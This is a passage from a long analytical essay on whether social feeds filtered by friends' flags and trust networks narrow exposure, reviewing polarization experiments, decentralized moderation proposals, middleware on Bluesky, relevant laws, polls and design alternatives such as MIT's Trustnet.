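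*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) used random variation in which news outlets Facebook users subscribed to. News from opposing outlets made people slightly less negative about the other party, by about 1 point on a 100-point scale, but Levy found no evidence that outlets' political leanings changed readers' political opinions. Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets, even when they had subscribed to them, so people's choice of sources was not the only cause of their narrow exposure.

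The findings of these two experiments can both be right, though researchers sometimes cite them as opposite findings about polarization. Bail and colleagues found a change in policy opinions, whereas Levy found a change in feelings about the other party. A Republican could read a Democratic newspaper for a month and think slightly better of Democrats afterward, while disagreeing with its editorials as much as before.

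The content also differed. Politicians and campaigners usually post to defend their own side, often by attacking the other, while news outlets also report on events that have little to do with party conflict. A reader who already distrusts the other side's politicians may treat each message as further evidence against them, as in Nguyen's disagreement-reinforcement mechanism. These explanations are plausible but untested. A researcher could test them by randomly assigning one platform's users to follow either opposing politicians or opposing news outlets, then measuring their policy opinions and their feelings about the other party.

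### Hostile posts

Newer experiments have changed feeds according to what posts express, not just which side they come from. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, later published in *Science*). A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes taken from an earlier study, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It classified a post as hostile if the post expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' usual feeds.

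Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. After three days without changes, the researchers ran two week-long experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). While using X, they also rated their anger from 0 to 100.

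| Change to feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth toward other party (95% confidence interval) | Anger while using X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 points (0.15 to 4.06) | −5.05 points |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.48 points (−4.79 to −0.17) | +5.13 points |

The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Both confidence intervals for warmth come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The changes in anger had faded by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that the changes in warmth equal about three years of the recent rise in affective polarization, but they did not test whether those changes lasted beyond the following day.

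The second experiment made people colder toward the other party by showing them more hostile posts from their own side. A feed ranked by friends' likes could do the same if those friends like posts that attack their political opponents. But no group received extra civil posts from its own side, so this experiment alone can't separate the effect of the posts' hostility from the effect of their politics.

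Nyhan and colleagues' experiment greatly reduced like-minded content but hardly changed the tone of people's feeds. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15 to 2.81 percent, about one post a day, and feelings toward the other party did not detectably change. Piccardi and colleagues moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down each feed and did find a change in those feelings. This suggests that a post's tone affects them more than its political side does.

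The newest-first experiment fits this explanation less well. It nearly halved uncivil content on Facebook without detectably reducing affective polarization. The newest-first feed also showed more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which may have canceled out the benefit. Many uncivil posts may also have had nothing to do with the parties.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested a wider range of changes over a longer period. They used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Each participant kept the platforms' usual ranking or got one of five alternatives:

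| Change to feed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|
| Promote posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Promote those posts and demote insults, outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
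| Add news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 standard deviations |

All five estimates were toward less polarization, with an average effect of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Part of that came from participants feeling cooler toward their own party, so their warmth toward the other party must have risen by less than 1.5 points. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, it rose by 2.11 points.

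Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance. Even if none of the changes had any effect, ten independent outcomes would have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5 percent level. Chance is a less likely explanation here because three of the ten were significant and Levy and Piccardi's team had found effects of a similar size. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

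Promoting constructive posts did not have a significant effect by itself, so demoting hostile posts seems to have helped. But the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Adding news worked about as well without targeting hostile posts, so tone is probably not the only thing that matters.

Hiding posts that friends flag could therefore affect hostility differently from promoting posts that friends like. Fay's like-minded friends would flag many of the other side's harsh posts, and hiding those posts might make her less hostile. The same friends might like harsh posts from her own side, and promoting those posts might make her more hostile. In both cases she would see a smaller share of opposing posts, so that share would be a poor guide to the harm.

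### What a small average effect leaves open

An average effect close to zero can hide a large effect on a small share of users. If 5 percent of users became more hostile by half a standard deviation and nobody else changed, average hostility would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, so 5 percent would be more than 11 million people.

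Averages can also hide opposite effects in different groups. Iyer reports that leaving Facebook made strong Democrats more polarized and seemed to make strong Republicans less so, although the estimate for Republicans could be due to chance.

Nyhan and colleagues checked whether the effects were larger in particular groups. About a fifth of Facebook users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, which makes them the most likely to be in a filter bubble. Yet the experiment had no detectably different effect on participants who had more like-minded exposure beforehand. None of the 272 planned subgroup tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This makes large effects on broad groups less likely, but a survey of volunteers could easily miss small extremist movements.

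Harm could also build up slowly. A rise in hostility of 0.01 standard deviations every three months would be too small for any of these experiments to detect, but it would add up to 0.4 standard deviations over ten years. There is little sign of this so far. Feelings changed no more in the six-month experiment than in the one that altered feeds for a week, though this comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments made different changes.

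Nyhan and colleagues say that adding like-minded posts might do more harm than removing them does good. They did not test this because they thought making feeds more one-sided would be less ethical. The X experiment offers some support for this possibility, since adding about 11 hostile posts a day changed feelings roughly as much as demoting about 85.

Another possibility is that narrower exposure does not harm most people's attitudes. People also learn about politics from television, colleagues and family, and politics is a small part of most social media feeds. Friends' flags cut the opposing share of the political posts Fay sees from 30 to 20 percent. Judging by the 2020 experiments, a change of that size probably wouldn't make her noticeably more extreme or hostile within three months.

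### Not knowing what was hidden

A filter might wrong people even if it never changes their opinions. Suppose Fay's housemates secretly throw away letters from people whose politics they dislike. Fay has reason to object even if none of the letters would have persuaded her, because she would have wanted to decide for herself whether to read them. The senders can complain too, since they may think Fay ignored them.

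Experiments on attitudes can't settle this claim, but they show that people easily miss changes to their feeds. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, 74 percent of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, although they knew they had installed software for an experiment.

One reply is that every feed leaves things out, and nobody is wronged when a newspaper editor rejects an article or a spam filter catches a scam. Fay may also have turned on the rule that hides what her friends flag. If she understood the rule, this answers much of the complaint, but agreeing to a rule isn't the same as agreeing to each of its results. Someone who asks an assistant to throw out junk mail hasn't agreed to lose a letter from a cousin. The complaint is strongest when Fay would have wanted to see the hidden post and can't find out that it is missing. A notice she could tap to see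 the post would answer most of the complaint, even if she rarely looked.

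## The case for and against letting networks decide instead of platforms

Companies that rank feeds also hide posts without telling anyone, so the complaints about friends' flags may apply to them too. Massa and Avesani, who tested trust metrics on Epinions, described two extremes: a system that gives everyone the majority's verdict, which risks a tyranny of the majority, and one that gives each user the verdict of people they trust, which risks echo chambers.

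Massa saw dangers in both personalized services and global metrics. In a blog post, *Boycott the Daily Me!* (2004), he recalled that most people he knew opposed the invasion of Iraq, and that he often wrongly assumed all Italians did. He feared that personalized services would make it even easier never to meet anyone who disagreed. But he disliked global metrics because they "tend to standardize", and guessed that the right approach was somewhere in the middle. He was still discussing how to balance the two in *Trust It Forward* (2012).

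A company that curates posts centrally can protect an unpopular group from the majority's flags, but it can also remove opinions that most users would accept. Anyone who wants to take these decisions away from companies has to say whether the majority or each user's own network should make them instead.

Supporters of letting networks decide give four reasons. First, no single organization should control what everyone sees. Second, people disagree about what is objectionable, so any single rule will be unfair to someone. Third, users can question the judgment of people they know and stop relying on it. Fourth, large groups of strangers have much less power to manipulate what a user sees.

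### No single censor

In *Protocols, Not Platforms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argues that social media should work more like email. Someone who dislikes Gmail can move to another provider and still write to friends who use Gmail. If posts also traveled over an open protocol, many organizations could offer filters for the same posts, and users could choose among them or adjust the settings themselves.

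Masnick's example is Alex Jones, a conspiracy theorist whom the large platforms removed after public pressure. Jones's supporters then accused the companies of political bias. If users could have chosen their own filters, people who distrusted Jones could have blocked him much earlier, his supporters could have kept listening, and no company would have had to decide for everyone.

Governments would also find it harder to suppress a post if thousands of separate circles of friends decided what to hide, because there would be no central decision-maker to pressure. Techdirt's *We Shouldn't Want Internet Giants Deciding Who To Silence* quotes David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as saying that platforms have repeatedly given in to censorship demands from authoritarian regimes.

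The objection to letting networks decide is that somebody still has to write the software, set the number of flags that hides a post, and run the servers. Control can also become concentrated again. Kleppmann (2021), in *Decentralised content moderation*, noted that about 10 percent of Mastodon's servers had almost half of its users. Companies that provide the infrastructure have power too, as when Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021.

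In *A Pluralist Approach to Democratizing Online Discourse*, Chen, Schmitt and colleagues (2021) proposed a system to spread control widely, but still expected a few services to become dominant. Their answer was to let users who disliked one service easily take their posts and choice of moderators to another, so taking over a service would gain little. They thought this would also need open standards and legislation, because companies profit from keeping users from leaving.

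This answer is reasonable, but it supports open systems more than relying on friends' judgments. Facebook could rank every post by friends' reactions and still control the weights, the closeness scores and the list of friends. A platform that let users switch to an outside filter would give up more power, even if the filter ignored their friends.

### Disagreement about what is objectionable

Kleppmann points out that one culture may be relaxed about nudity and sensitive about violence, while another may be the opposite. A global platform with one rule will be too strict for some people and too lenient for others.

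Suppose 60 percent of users are happy to see swearing and 40 percent want to avoid it. Any single rule for everyone gives at least 40 percent of users the wrong result. Now suppose the platform instead follows the majority preference among each user's friends, which matches the user's own preference for 90 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second. Then 18 percent of users get the wrong result (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%).

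However, a swearing filter that each user could turn on or off would give everyone the right result without involving friends. Disagreement is therefore a better argument for personal settings than for network-weighted visibility. Friends' judgments are more useful when a user can't make the rule in advance. Someone who has never heard of a particular scam can't set a filter for it, but a friend who has just lost money to it can flag it.

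Mistakes by friends also reach fewer people. Masnick argues that no company can moderate well at the scale of the large platforms, even with 99 percent accuracy. At that rate, a company that made a billion decisions a day would make 10 million mistakes. Circles of friends might make just as many, but each mistake would affect only the people who relied on that circle. The disadvantage is that nobody else would notice. When a large platform wrongly removes a famous photograph, newspapers report it and the company may restore it, but a cousin's post that friends wrongly hid would get no such attention.

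The argument from disagreement also applies only to posts that mainly affect their readers, such as posts with swearing. A post that publishes someone's home address and urges people to go there can endanger that person whether or not its readers find it objectionable. People can also resolve some disagreements. Kleppmann observes that Wikipedia's editors manage to agree on articles about contentious subjects, though he thinks Wikipedia's standards would make social media joyless.

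### Judges whom users know

People have always relied on acquaintances they trust, and on the people those acquaintances trust, for reliable information. In *Open Rating Systems*, Guha used this observation to design a system in which anyone could rate content without a central gatekeeper. A user can ask a friend why they flagged a post, and stop relying on that friend if the answer is bad, but very few people can question a company's moderator. Masnick adds that those moderators often have to decide quickly and without knowing the context.

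But users can't question a decision they don't know about. Alexander Cobleigh, who designed TrustNet, suggests that software should tell users who hid whom and why, so that they notice when someone starts to abuse the power to hide people.

Techdirt's readers have argued over a simple version of this. When enough of them flag a comment, the site replaces the text with a notice that the community has flagged it, and anyone can click to read the comment. One reader objected under Masnick's post that "you do not have the right to censor them for me". Others answered that anyone could still read the comments by clicking, and that people are free to choose whom they associate with. One reader said the link didn't work, so for that person the comments were effectively removed. Another thought the notice drew attention to the hidden comments. Techdirt counts flags from all its readers, not just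 friends, but the same notice would work in a network-weighted feed.

Withdrawing trust can also be awkward. If an app treats everyone a user follows as a moderator, they can only stop a sister's flags from hiding posts by unfollowing her. TrustNet avoids this by separating areas of trust, but users then have more settings to manage.

This reason is much weaker when the "known" person is famous. EigenKarma's developers expected that if everyone used their system, many people would gather around charismatic leaders. Suppose 500,000 people trust a comedian as a moderator on TrustNet, and the comedian hides a journalist after an argument. The journalist could disappear from the feeds of all 500,000. The comedian has no published rules, no duty to give a reason and no appeals process.

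Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation criticizes companies' policies as "top-down and authoritarian in nature" and says users need a way to challenge decisions. That criticism also applies to the comedian. Masnick would reply that people can switch to a better filter. This is a check if users compare filters, but someone who followed the comedian for jokes may never look at what the comedian hides.

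### Private judgments

A trust graph can reveal what people think of one another, including opinions they would never express openly. In EigenKarma, for example, a single upvote could expose whom someone else trusted. A commenter on the project also warned that an attacker could use this information to find a trusted friend whose account was worth compromising.

Keeping flaggers' names secret doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an app hides a post from a user after three of their contacts flag it, and Dov wants to know whether Ana flagged one of his posts. He opens a new account that follows his main account, Ana and two fake accounts. He flags the post from both fakes. If it disappears from the new account's feed, Ana must have flagged it too. This works on any network where people can follow Ana without her permission.

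The app could make some decisions at random, so that a missing post no longer proved anything. But users would then see some posts their friends had flagged and miss others that hardly anyone had. Dov could also repeat the test with more accounts and average the results. EigenKarma's developers thought they could make a user's trust graph hard to extract but not hide it perfectly.

The previous argument for networks conflicts with privacy. Ana can be held accountable for her flag only if Dov, or at least her friends, can find out about it. If everyone can see it, people may stop flagging posts by their managers, relatives or anyone they fear. Some participants in the EigenKarma discussion preferred an open graph to a secret one like YouTube's, because users would at least know what they were revealing. With central curation, the company knows what each user has flagged but has less reason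 to tell the user's colleagues.

### Strangers who manipulate, and abuse the target can't see

Greene writes that powerful people have manipulated flagging procedures to silence political opponents. If a platform acts on the total number of flags, such a campaign only needs enough accounts. In a network-weighted feed, ten thousand strangers can't hide a post from a user unless some of the user's own contacts join in. This resistance to flagging campaigns is a good argument for local judgments, although fake accounts can still enter a user's network through careless friends.

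Collective filters have also protected people from harassment. Kleppmann gives the example of GamerGate, a misogynistic harassment campaign in 2014. Twitter hadn't stopped the abuse, so the people targeted worked together to avoid seeing it, using a tool called ggautoblocker that automatically blocked large numbers of abusive accounts.

But the abusers could still see one another's posts. A woman who blocks a thousand people no longer reads their threats, but they can keep spreading lies about her or planning to turn up at her house, and she may now be the last to find out. Better filters for the target can't prevent this, because the danger comes from people who want to see those posts.

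Kleppmann similarly argues that if people saw only posts from friends and friends of friends, he would probably see no neo-Nazis, but someone else could see almost nothing but extremist posts and become radicalized. He concludes that filters chosen by users are an important part of reducing harm but "not sufficient", and that social networks also need minimum standards for what anyone can post.

As a partial answer, EigenKarma's developers argued that users with good judgment would cut their ties to dysfunctional groups, leaving those groups isolated. That could protect the rest of the network, but it might make an abusive group harder for outsiders to notice.

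Kleppmann doesn't want companies to set the minimum standards. He proposes that users elect a board with members from different political camps, and that every user occasionally serve as a moderator, as in jury duty. When these moderators disagreed, more people would join the discussion, and the board would settle any remaining cases.

If users shared the work of moderation, each might need to spend only a little time on it. Kleppmann puts Facebook's moderation staff at about 15,000 people. If each works 2,000 hours a year, that is 30 million hours, or less than two minutes a year for each of a billion users. But untrained people would work more slowly, several would have to review each disputed post, and some would have to look at horrifying material. Kleppmann reports that J. Nathan Matias doubts volunteers could handle moderation on this scale, since Facebook reportedly spends $500 million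 a year on it.

An elected board also brings back the danger of majority tyranny. If 70 percent of users belong to one political camp, that camp can win most of the seats and write rules against the other camp's opinions. Kleppmann hopes that a diverse board would be fairer and more legitimate, but admits that his proposals are "probably naive".

### Content that friends can't be left to judge

Friends' flags are useless against a group that trades images of child sexual abuse, because everyone in the group wants the images to stay up. Chen and colleagues faced this problem, since their design lets anyone post anything and leaves moderation to the reader's software.

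In their system, anyone can publish a "moderation stream", a list of notes on which posts to hide or show, and users subscribe to the streams they want. Moderators can combine other people's streams into new ones. For illegal content, bodies such as the FBI or the Internet Watch Foundation, which compiles lists of web addresses to block, would publish streams that every app applied by default. Users could turn these off, but would risk prosecution for what they did afterward. Companies that store or transmit posts could also refuse to handle illegal ones.

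The default streams would protect people from coming across such images by accident. They would do less to stop people looking for the images, because those people have the most reason to turn the streams off. Police or storage companies would therefore still have to act, and their decisions would apply to everyone, whatever a user's friends thought. Police could also expand an official blocklist, for example by adding jokes about the king in a country where insulting him is a crime.

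### Whether separate groups are a problem

Ranking and hiding posts by what a user's network does can narrow what the user sees, at least in some networks, such as those of the Republican accounts in the Twitter audit. Supporters of letting networks decide can reply that this does not happen everywhere, or that some narrowing is acceptable.

One reader of the EigenKarma proposal worried that people who upvoted their own political tribe would see more and more of that tribe's posts. Another replied that this would happen only if the system filtered posts by default, not if it just displayed a trust score beside each name. The second reader is right about filtering, but a low score beside every opponent's name could still lead users to distrust those people.

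Some commenters made the more radical argument that separation can be good. One thought it was good for people who despise each other to have less contact, because violence usually comes from forcing hostile groups together. Another suspected that Twitter polarized people mainly by showing them the worse half of what the other side wrote. Others pointed out that a small forum may need protection when thousands of newcomers arrive at once, or when its subject requires technical knowledge.

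Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X gives some support for avoiding hostile posts. But it didn't remove civil posts by opponents, so it doesn't show that people are better off without any contact with them. Separation is easier to defend on a mathematics forum than in people's main source of news. Political opponents vote in the same elections and live under the same laws, so they need some idea of what the other side wants. Massa's mistake about Italian opinion shows how easily people can lose that knowledge.

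Masnick acknowledges concerns that people who choose a filter from their own political party will end up in filter bubbles, but expects the effect to be limited. Majority rule also narrows feeds. In the earlier example of Fay and Gus, site-wide flags removed far more of his own side's posts from Gus's feed than his friends' flags did. Someone in Gus's position could reasonably prefer to rely on friends' flags, despite the risk of an echo chamber.

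### Replacing the platform's choices or adding to them

Many of these objections apply only if friends' judgments completely replace central curation. The platform could instead continue to remove illegal and dangerous posts and let users choose who ranks and filters the rest.

Advocates call the outside services that would do this "middleware". The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford have promoted the idea since 2020 as a way to reduce platforms' power over political debate. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, describe other hoped-for benefits, including competition between services for users and filters that communities build around their own values. A civil rights organization might offer one filter and a trusted newspaper another. Middleware doesn't have to use the social graph, but one service could rank posts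 by friends' reactions.

Critics worry about privacy, cost and quality. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar sympathetic to the idea, points out that users who let an outside service read their feed also hand over posts by friends who never agreed to this. Zhou and colleagues add that it is unclear why outsiders would pay for the servers, or whether they could match the recommendations that billions of people are used to. Too many choices could also confuse or tire users.

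Bluesky provides the first large test. Its users have been able to build and share custom feeds since 2023, and more than 100,000 now exist. Zhou and colleagues analyzed 88,302 of them and interviewed 24 people who create feeds and two who develop tools for building them. The creators were unpaid hobbyists, and many paid for servers themselves. They disagreed about whether to make a profit. They got little feedback and lacked detailed data on how people used their feeds, while Bluesky had better data that it didn't share. Only a few had the skills to build powerful feeds without ready-made tools.

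Volunteers have built many custom feeds for Bluesky, but the experiment has not shown that these can replace a platform's own feed. Earlier studies found that most of the custom feeds only matched keywords, and that one outside tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85 percent of them in 2024. A user who switches from Bluesky's own feed to a custom one may therefore still depend on a single outside service.

How much power a company gives up also depends on which posts the outside service can reach. Some tools only rearrange the feed that a platform has already delivered. As Zhou and colleagues note, such tools can't show a post that the platform left out. The table compares this with two other arrangements:

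| Arrangement | Can friends hide a post the platform would show? | Can friends bring back a post the platform ranked too low to see? | Does the platform still remove illegal posts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' judgments replace central curation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside service rearranges the delivered feed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside service can reach every post on the platform | Yes | Yes | Yes |

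The second arrangement does little for someone who fears censorship by the company, since friends can only hide additional posts. The third addresses that fear better while keeping minimum standards, although the company still decides what to remove entirely. This arrangement also needs the platform's cooperation. According to *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025), the large centralized platforms no longer give the public open access to their data through APIs, the interfaces that outside software uses, which makes such tools difficult to build.

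Zhou and colleagues describe a proposed hybrid called Compass, in which the platform's algorithm does the large-scale personalization and users add simple adjustments on top. This would be easier for users than choosing a complete algorithm, but the platform would keep most of its influence over what they see.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommendation system that isn't based on profiling. EU data-protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, including their interests, behavior or reliability. A feed that shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, easily meets the requirement.

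It is unclear whether a network-weighted feed would qualify as the alternative without profiling that the EU rule requires. Facebook's model of how close two friends are almost certainly counts as profiling. A trust metric may count as well, since it uses people's statements to estimate how reliable others are. A rule that only counts friends' flags is harder to classify. The EU rule therefore lets users opt out of profiling, but doesn't guarantee them a feed ranked by their friends.

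California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Both allow a service to show posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow, as long as it doesn't select or rank them using other information about the minor. The restrictions therefore don't cover an ordinary following feed, but they probably do cover one that ranks the same posts by what the minor's friends liked, because the list of friends is information about the minor.

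American courts have limited such laws. Change Research (2026) reports that federal judges have struck down laws restricting algorithmic feeds for young users, though in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law. It also notes that Texas and Florida tried to stop platforms from moderating posts by viewpoint, and that the Supreme Court raised serious constitutional concerns in 2024. A law that forced platforms to allow outside filters could face a similar challenge if it interfered with how companies arrange their own feeds.

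Changes in liability law could discourage platforms from letting networks decide. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to repeal Section 230. Without that protection, a company would take a greater legal risk by leaving decisions about harmful posts to users' friends.

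### What users want

Many Americans distrust the companies that currently decide which posts people see. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that about seven in ten say social media companies have too much political power, and 55 percent say the same of news outlets. *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports majority support for more government rules on how these companies do business. But people who want companies to have less power may prefer to give it to regulators rather than to their own social networks.

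More Americans also say they prefer chronological feeds than algorithmic ones, by 46 to 26 percent in YouGov's 2026 poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. The heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds, by 44 to 38 percent.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. Age could explain part of the pattern. In a January 2025 survey of 1,156 adults, YouGov found that 51 percent of people under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds, compared with 16 percent of older adults. It also found that 43 percent of the younger group spent at least five hours a day on social media, compared with 13 percent of the older group. Researchers would have to compare heavy and light users of the same age, or follow the same people as their use changed, to separate the two explanations.

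People's poll answers may also differ from what they do. According to Techdirt's *Musk, Twitter, Bluesky & The Future Of Content Moderation (Part II)*, few Twitter users turned on the newest-first feed when they had the option. Some may have liked the algorithm more than they admitted, while others may not have known about the setting or bothered to change it.

None of these polls included a question about a feed ranked or filtered by friends' reactions. The closest one, in the January 2025 survey, was about moderation. Twenty-two percent wanted users to report posts and a team of moderators to review the reports, slightly fewer than the 25 percent who wanted human moderators to find and remove bad posts themselves. Both options leave the final decision with moderators. In the same survey, 48 percent said social media companies have a responsibility to expose users to diverse perspectives,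 and 27 percent said they don't.

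## Design changes that reduce the narrowing, and what they cost

The app in Fay's example uses a very crude rule that removes a post after three flags of any kind from any of her contacts, and leaves no sign that the post existed. A designer could change every part of that rule, and each change would weaken a different premise of the argument that such rules create filter bubbles. Most of these changes would also let more abuse through or give some power back to whoever runs the app.

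### Asking what is wrong with a post

An app with a single flag button can't distinguish a threat from an annoying opinion. It could instead offer two buttons, "abusive" and "I disagree", and hide posts only in response to the first. Hiding would then depend less on whether people agree with a post. Fay's allies flag 6 percent of opposing posts, and her opposing contacts flag her side's posts at the same rate. If two-thirds of the flags in each direction only express disagreement, both rates fall to 2 percent. The app then hides 6 percent of opposing posts instead of 46 percent, and 2 percent of posts from her own side instead of 8 percent.

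The improvement depends on users pressing "abusive" only for abusive posts. Once they learn that only this button makes a post disappear, anyone who wants an argument gone has a reason to press it. Others will press it because they sincerely consider an opposing post abusive. Participants in Ashokkumar and colleagues' experiments were more likely to delete opposing comments even when the comments were courteous. If a politically mixed panel keeps rejecting a user's abuse flags, the app could give that user less weight, but someone would have to choose the panel.

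### Leaving a notice

An app can also blur a flagged post or put a warning over it. The post is still one tap away, which weakens the premise that the filter removes cross-cutting content. But this restores little exposure. If Fay opens a quarter of the posts behind warnings, the opposing share of what she reads rises only from 20 to 23 percent. The warnings are more useful for letting her check her friends' judgment. If she opens three of the posts and finds a reasonable argument in each, she can turn the filter off.

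Naming the people who flagged the post, with their reasons, would make that check easier. Fay might ignore a flag from an uncle who reports everything. But naming them would take away her friends' privacy and could make her distrust the post's author. An app could show the reasons and leave out the names unless the flaggers agree to be named, though Fay would then have to judge the reasons without knowing who gave them.

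For someone facing harassment, a notice that a post was hidden is worse than no notice, because they learn that another threat has arrived and are tempted to look. Users should probably be able to choose full removal for abuse aimed at them and notices for everything else.

### Two trials at MIT

Researchers at MIT have built and tested two systems that combine several of these changes. *Leveraging Structured Trusted-Peer Assessments to Combat Misinformation* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and Karger, 2022) describes Trustnet, a small news-sharing site separate from Cobleigh's TrustNet. The idea came from a doctor who kept commenting on anti-vaccine posts on Facebook to explain why they were false. Facebook treated the comments as engagement and showed the posts to the doctor's friends.

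On Trustnet, users mark articles as accurate or inaccurate and give a reason. They also choose, privately, whose assessments they trust. Following someone is separate from trusting them, so a user can read a cousin's posts without relying on the cousin's assessments. Users can filter their feeds to show, for example, only articles that people they trust have confirmed, only those these people have refuted, or only those they disagree about.

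The researchers surveyed 192 people who share and discuss news online. Some wanted inaccurate posts removed from their feeds, while others wanted them kept but labeled. Fourteen people then used Trustnet for a week, each joining with at least one person they knew. They agreed to spend 15 minutes on the site and share two posts each day, and they had to assess each article before sharing it. The researchers also ran an account that shared about nine articles a day from across the political spectrum.

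The participants posted 213 assessments. One participant normally filtered the feed to show only articles that trusted sources had confirmed, but sometimes turned the filters off "to see what was around". Another left refuted articles in the feed out of curiosity, and a third used the "refuted" filter to find material they wouldn't normally see.

Two labels were too few. One participant marked a Breitbart article as accurate because a politician had said what it reported, but complained that its slant was "hard to capture" in a yes-or-no vote. Others disagreed about whether satire could be accurate. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest separate labels for opinion, satire and misleading headlines. With an "abusive" button, users would probably disagree in a similar way about sarcasm.

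Jahanbakhsh and Karger (2024), in *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation*, moved these functions into a browser extension that works on most websites without their cooperation. Thirty-two people used it for two weeks and made 641 assessments. The extension faded links that a user's trusted sources had marked as inaccurate, but left them readable. The researchers chose fading because seeing a false headline even once can make it seem truer later, which is a drawback of any notice that leaves the text visible. Some participants found the fading helpful, and others considered it censorship. On average, participants rated how useful such a tool would be if many people adopted it at 2.57 out of 5. Their most common worry was that assessors would abuse their power.

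Both papers respond to the objection that such filters create echo chambers. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that participants looked for refuted articles, and argue that people who control their own filters can leave a bubble whenever they like. They also propose drawing attention to the one friend who disagrees. The extension does a version of this by giving a page an orange "split opinion" label, instead of a slightly less green one, when nine trusted people mark it as accurate and one marks it as inaccurate. A larger system could also recommend strangers who usually agree with the user but disagree about that article. Jahanbakhsh and Karger add that the alternative is a governing body that decides what is good for people to see.

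Highlighting the lone dissenter is the most convincing of these answers, because it uses disagreement that already exists in the network and that a simple count would hide. It doesn't help a user who trusts nobody on the other side. The evidence that people seek out refuted articles is weak. It comes from a few of the 14 participants, 11 of whom were Democrats, in a week when researchers had asked them to explore a new site and had stocked it with varied news. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that friends' assessments might reinforce false beliefs in extremely polarized communities.

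### Trust by topic and distance

The extension's users wanted different judges for different subjects. For health they named medical specialists and patients, and for foreign affairs they named immigrants and journalists from other countries. Choosing judges by topic makes them less likely to share the user's politics, because the friend who knows most about phone scams may vote for the other party. This helps much less with political posts, since many people would choose political allies to judge those. The software also has to decide what each post is about, and a post on vaccine mandates could count as either health or politics. Each topic will have fewer judges, so more posts will go unjudged.

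Limiting how far distrust spreads mainly weakens the premise that the loss grows. When any of Fay's 40 like-minded contacts could block an account on her behalf, an opposing account had a 92 percent chance of being blocked and an allied one had an 18 percent chance. If she accepts blocks from only five of those contacts, the chances fall to 27 and 2 percent. She loses far fewer opposing accounts, but an opposing account is now about 11 times as likely to be blocked as an allied one, up from 5 times. The five contacts judge accounts no more fairly than the 40 did, and she also gets fewer warnings about scammers.

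A designer could let recommendations travel two or three steps through the network and blocks only one, because Fay can scroll past a bad recommendation but can't see what a block has hidden. Blocks could also expire after six months unless someone renews them, so that an old quarrel doesn't shape a feed for years. There is little evidence on the right distances. *Surfacing Trust, Assessment, and Provenance for Better News Sharing* (2022), a shorter MIT paper on Trustnet, lists how quickly trust should fade with distance as an open question.

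### Reserving space for outsiders

A feed can set aside some of its space for posts from outside the user's network. This weakens both the premise that network-based filtering shows fewer opposing posts than the alternatives and the premise that the loss grows, because the user keeps discovering people whom friends would never have introduced. The space required depends on who the outsiders are. Friends' flags left Fay with a feed in which 20 percent of political posts came from the other side. To bring that back to 30 percent with outside posts that are evenly split, the app has to reserve a third of her feed:

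(2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 50%) = 30%

If only 35 percent of the outside posts come from the other side, the platform has to reserve two-thirds of the feed for outside posts, and friends no longer decide most of what the user sees. The tone of the posts also matters. Bail and colleagues found that Republicans who followed an account sharing Democratic politicians' messages became more conservative, so filling the reserved space with opponents' campaign posts could backfire.

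If the platform selects the outside posts, it regains some of the power that supporters of network-based filtering want to take away from it. Users could instead pick an independent feed, as they can on Bluesky, but those feeds have slants too. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, compared posts with identical text that different authors had published within two hours of each other, such as the same news headline from two accounts. Across 250 custom feeds, they found 64,853 sets of these posts competing for a place in the top 50 of the same feed at the same moment. In a third of the sets, one copy made the top 50 and another did not.

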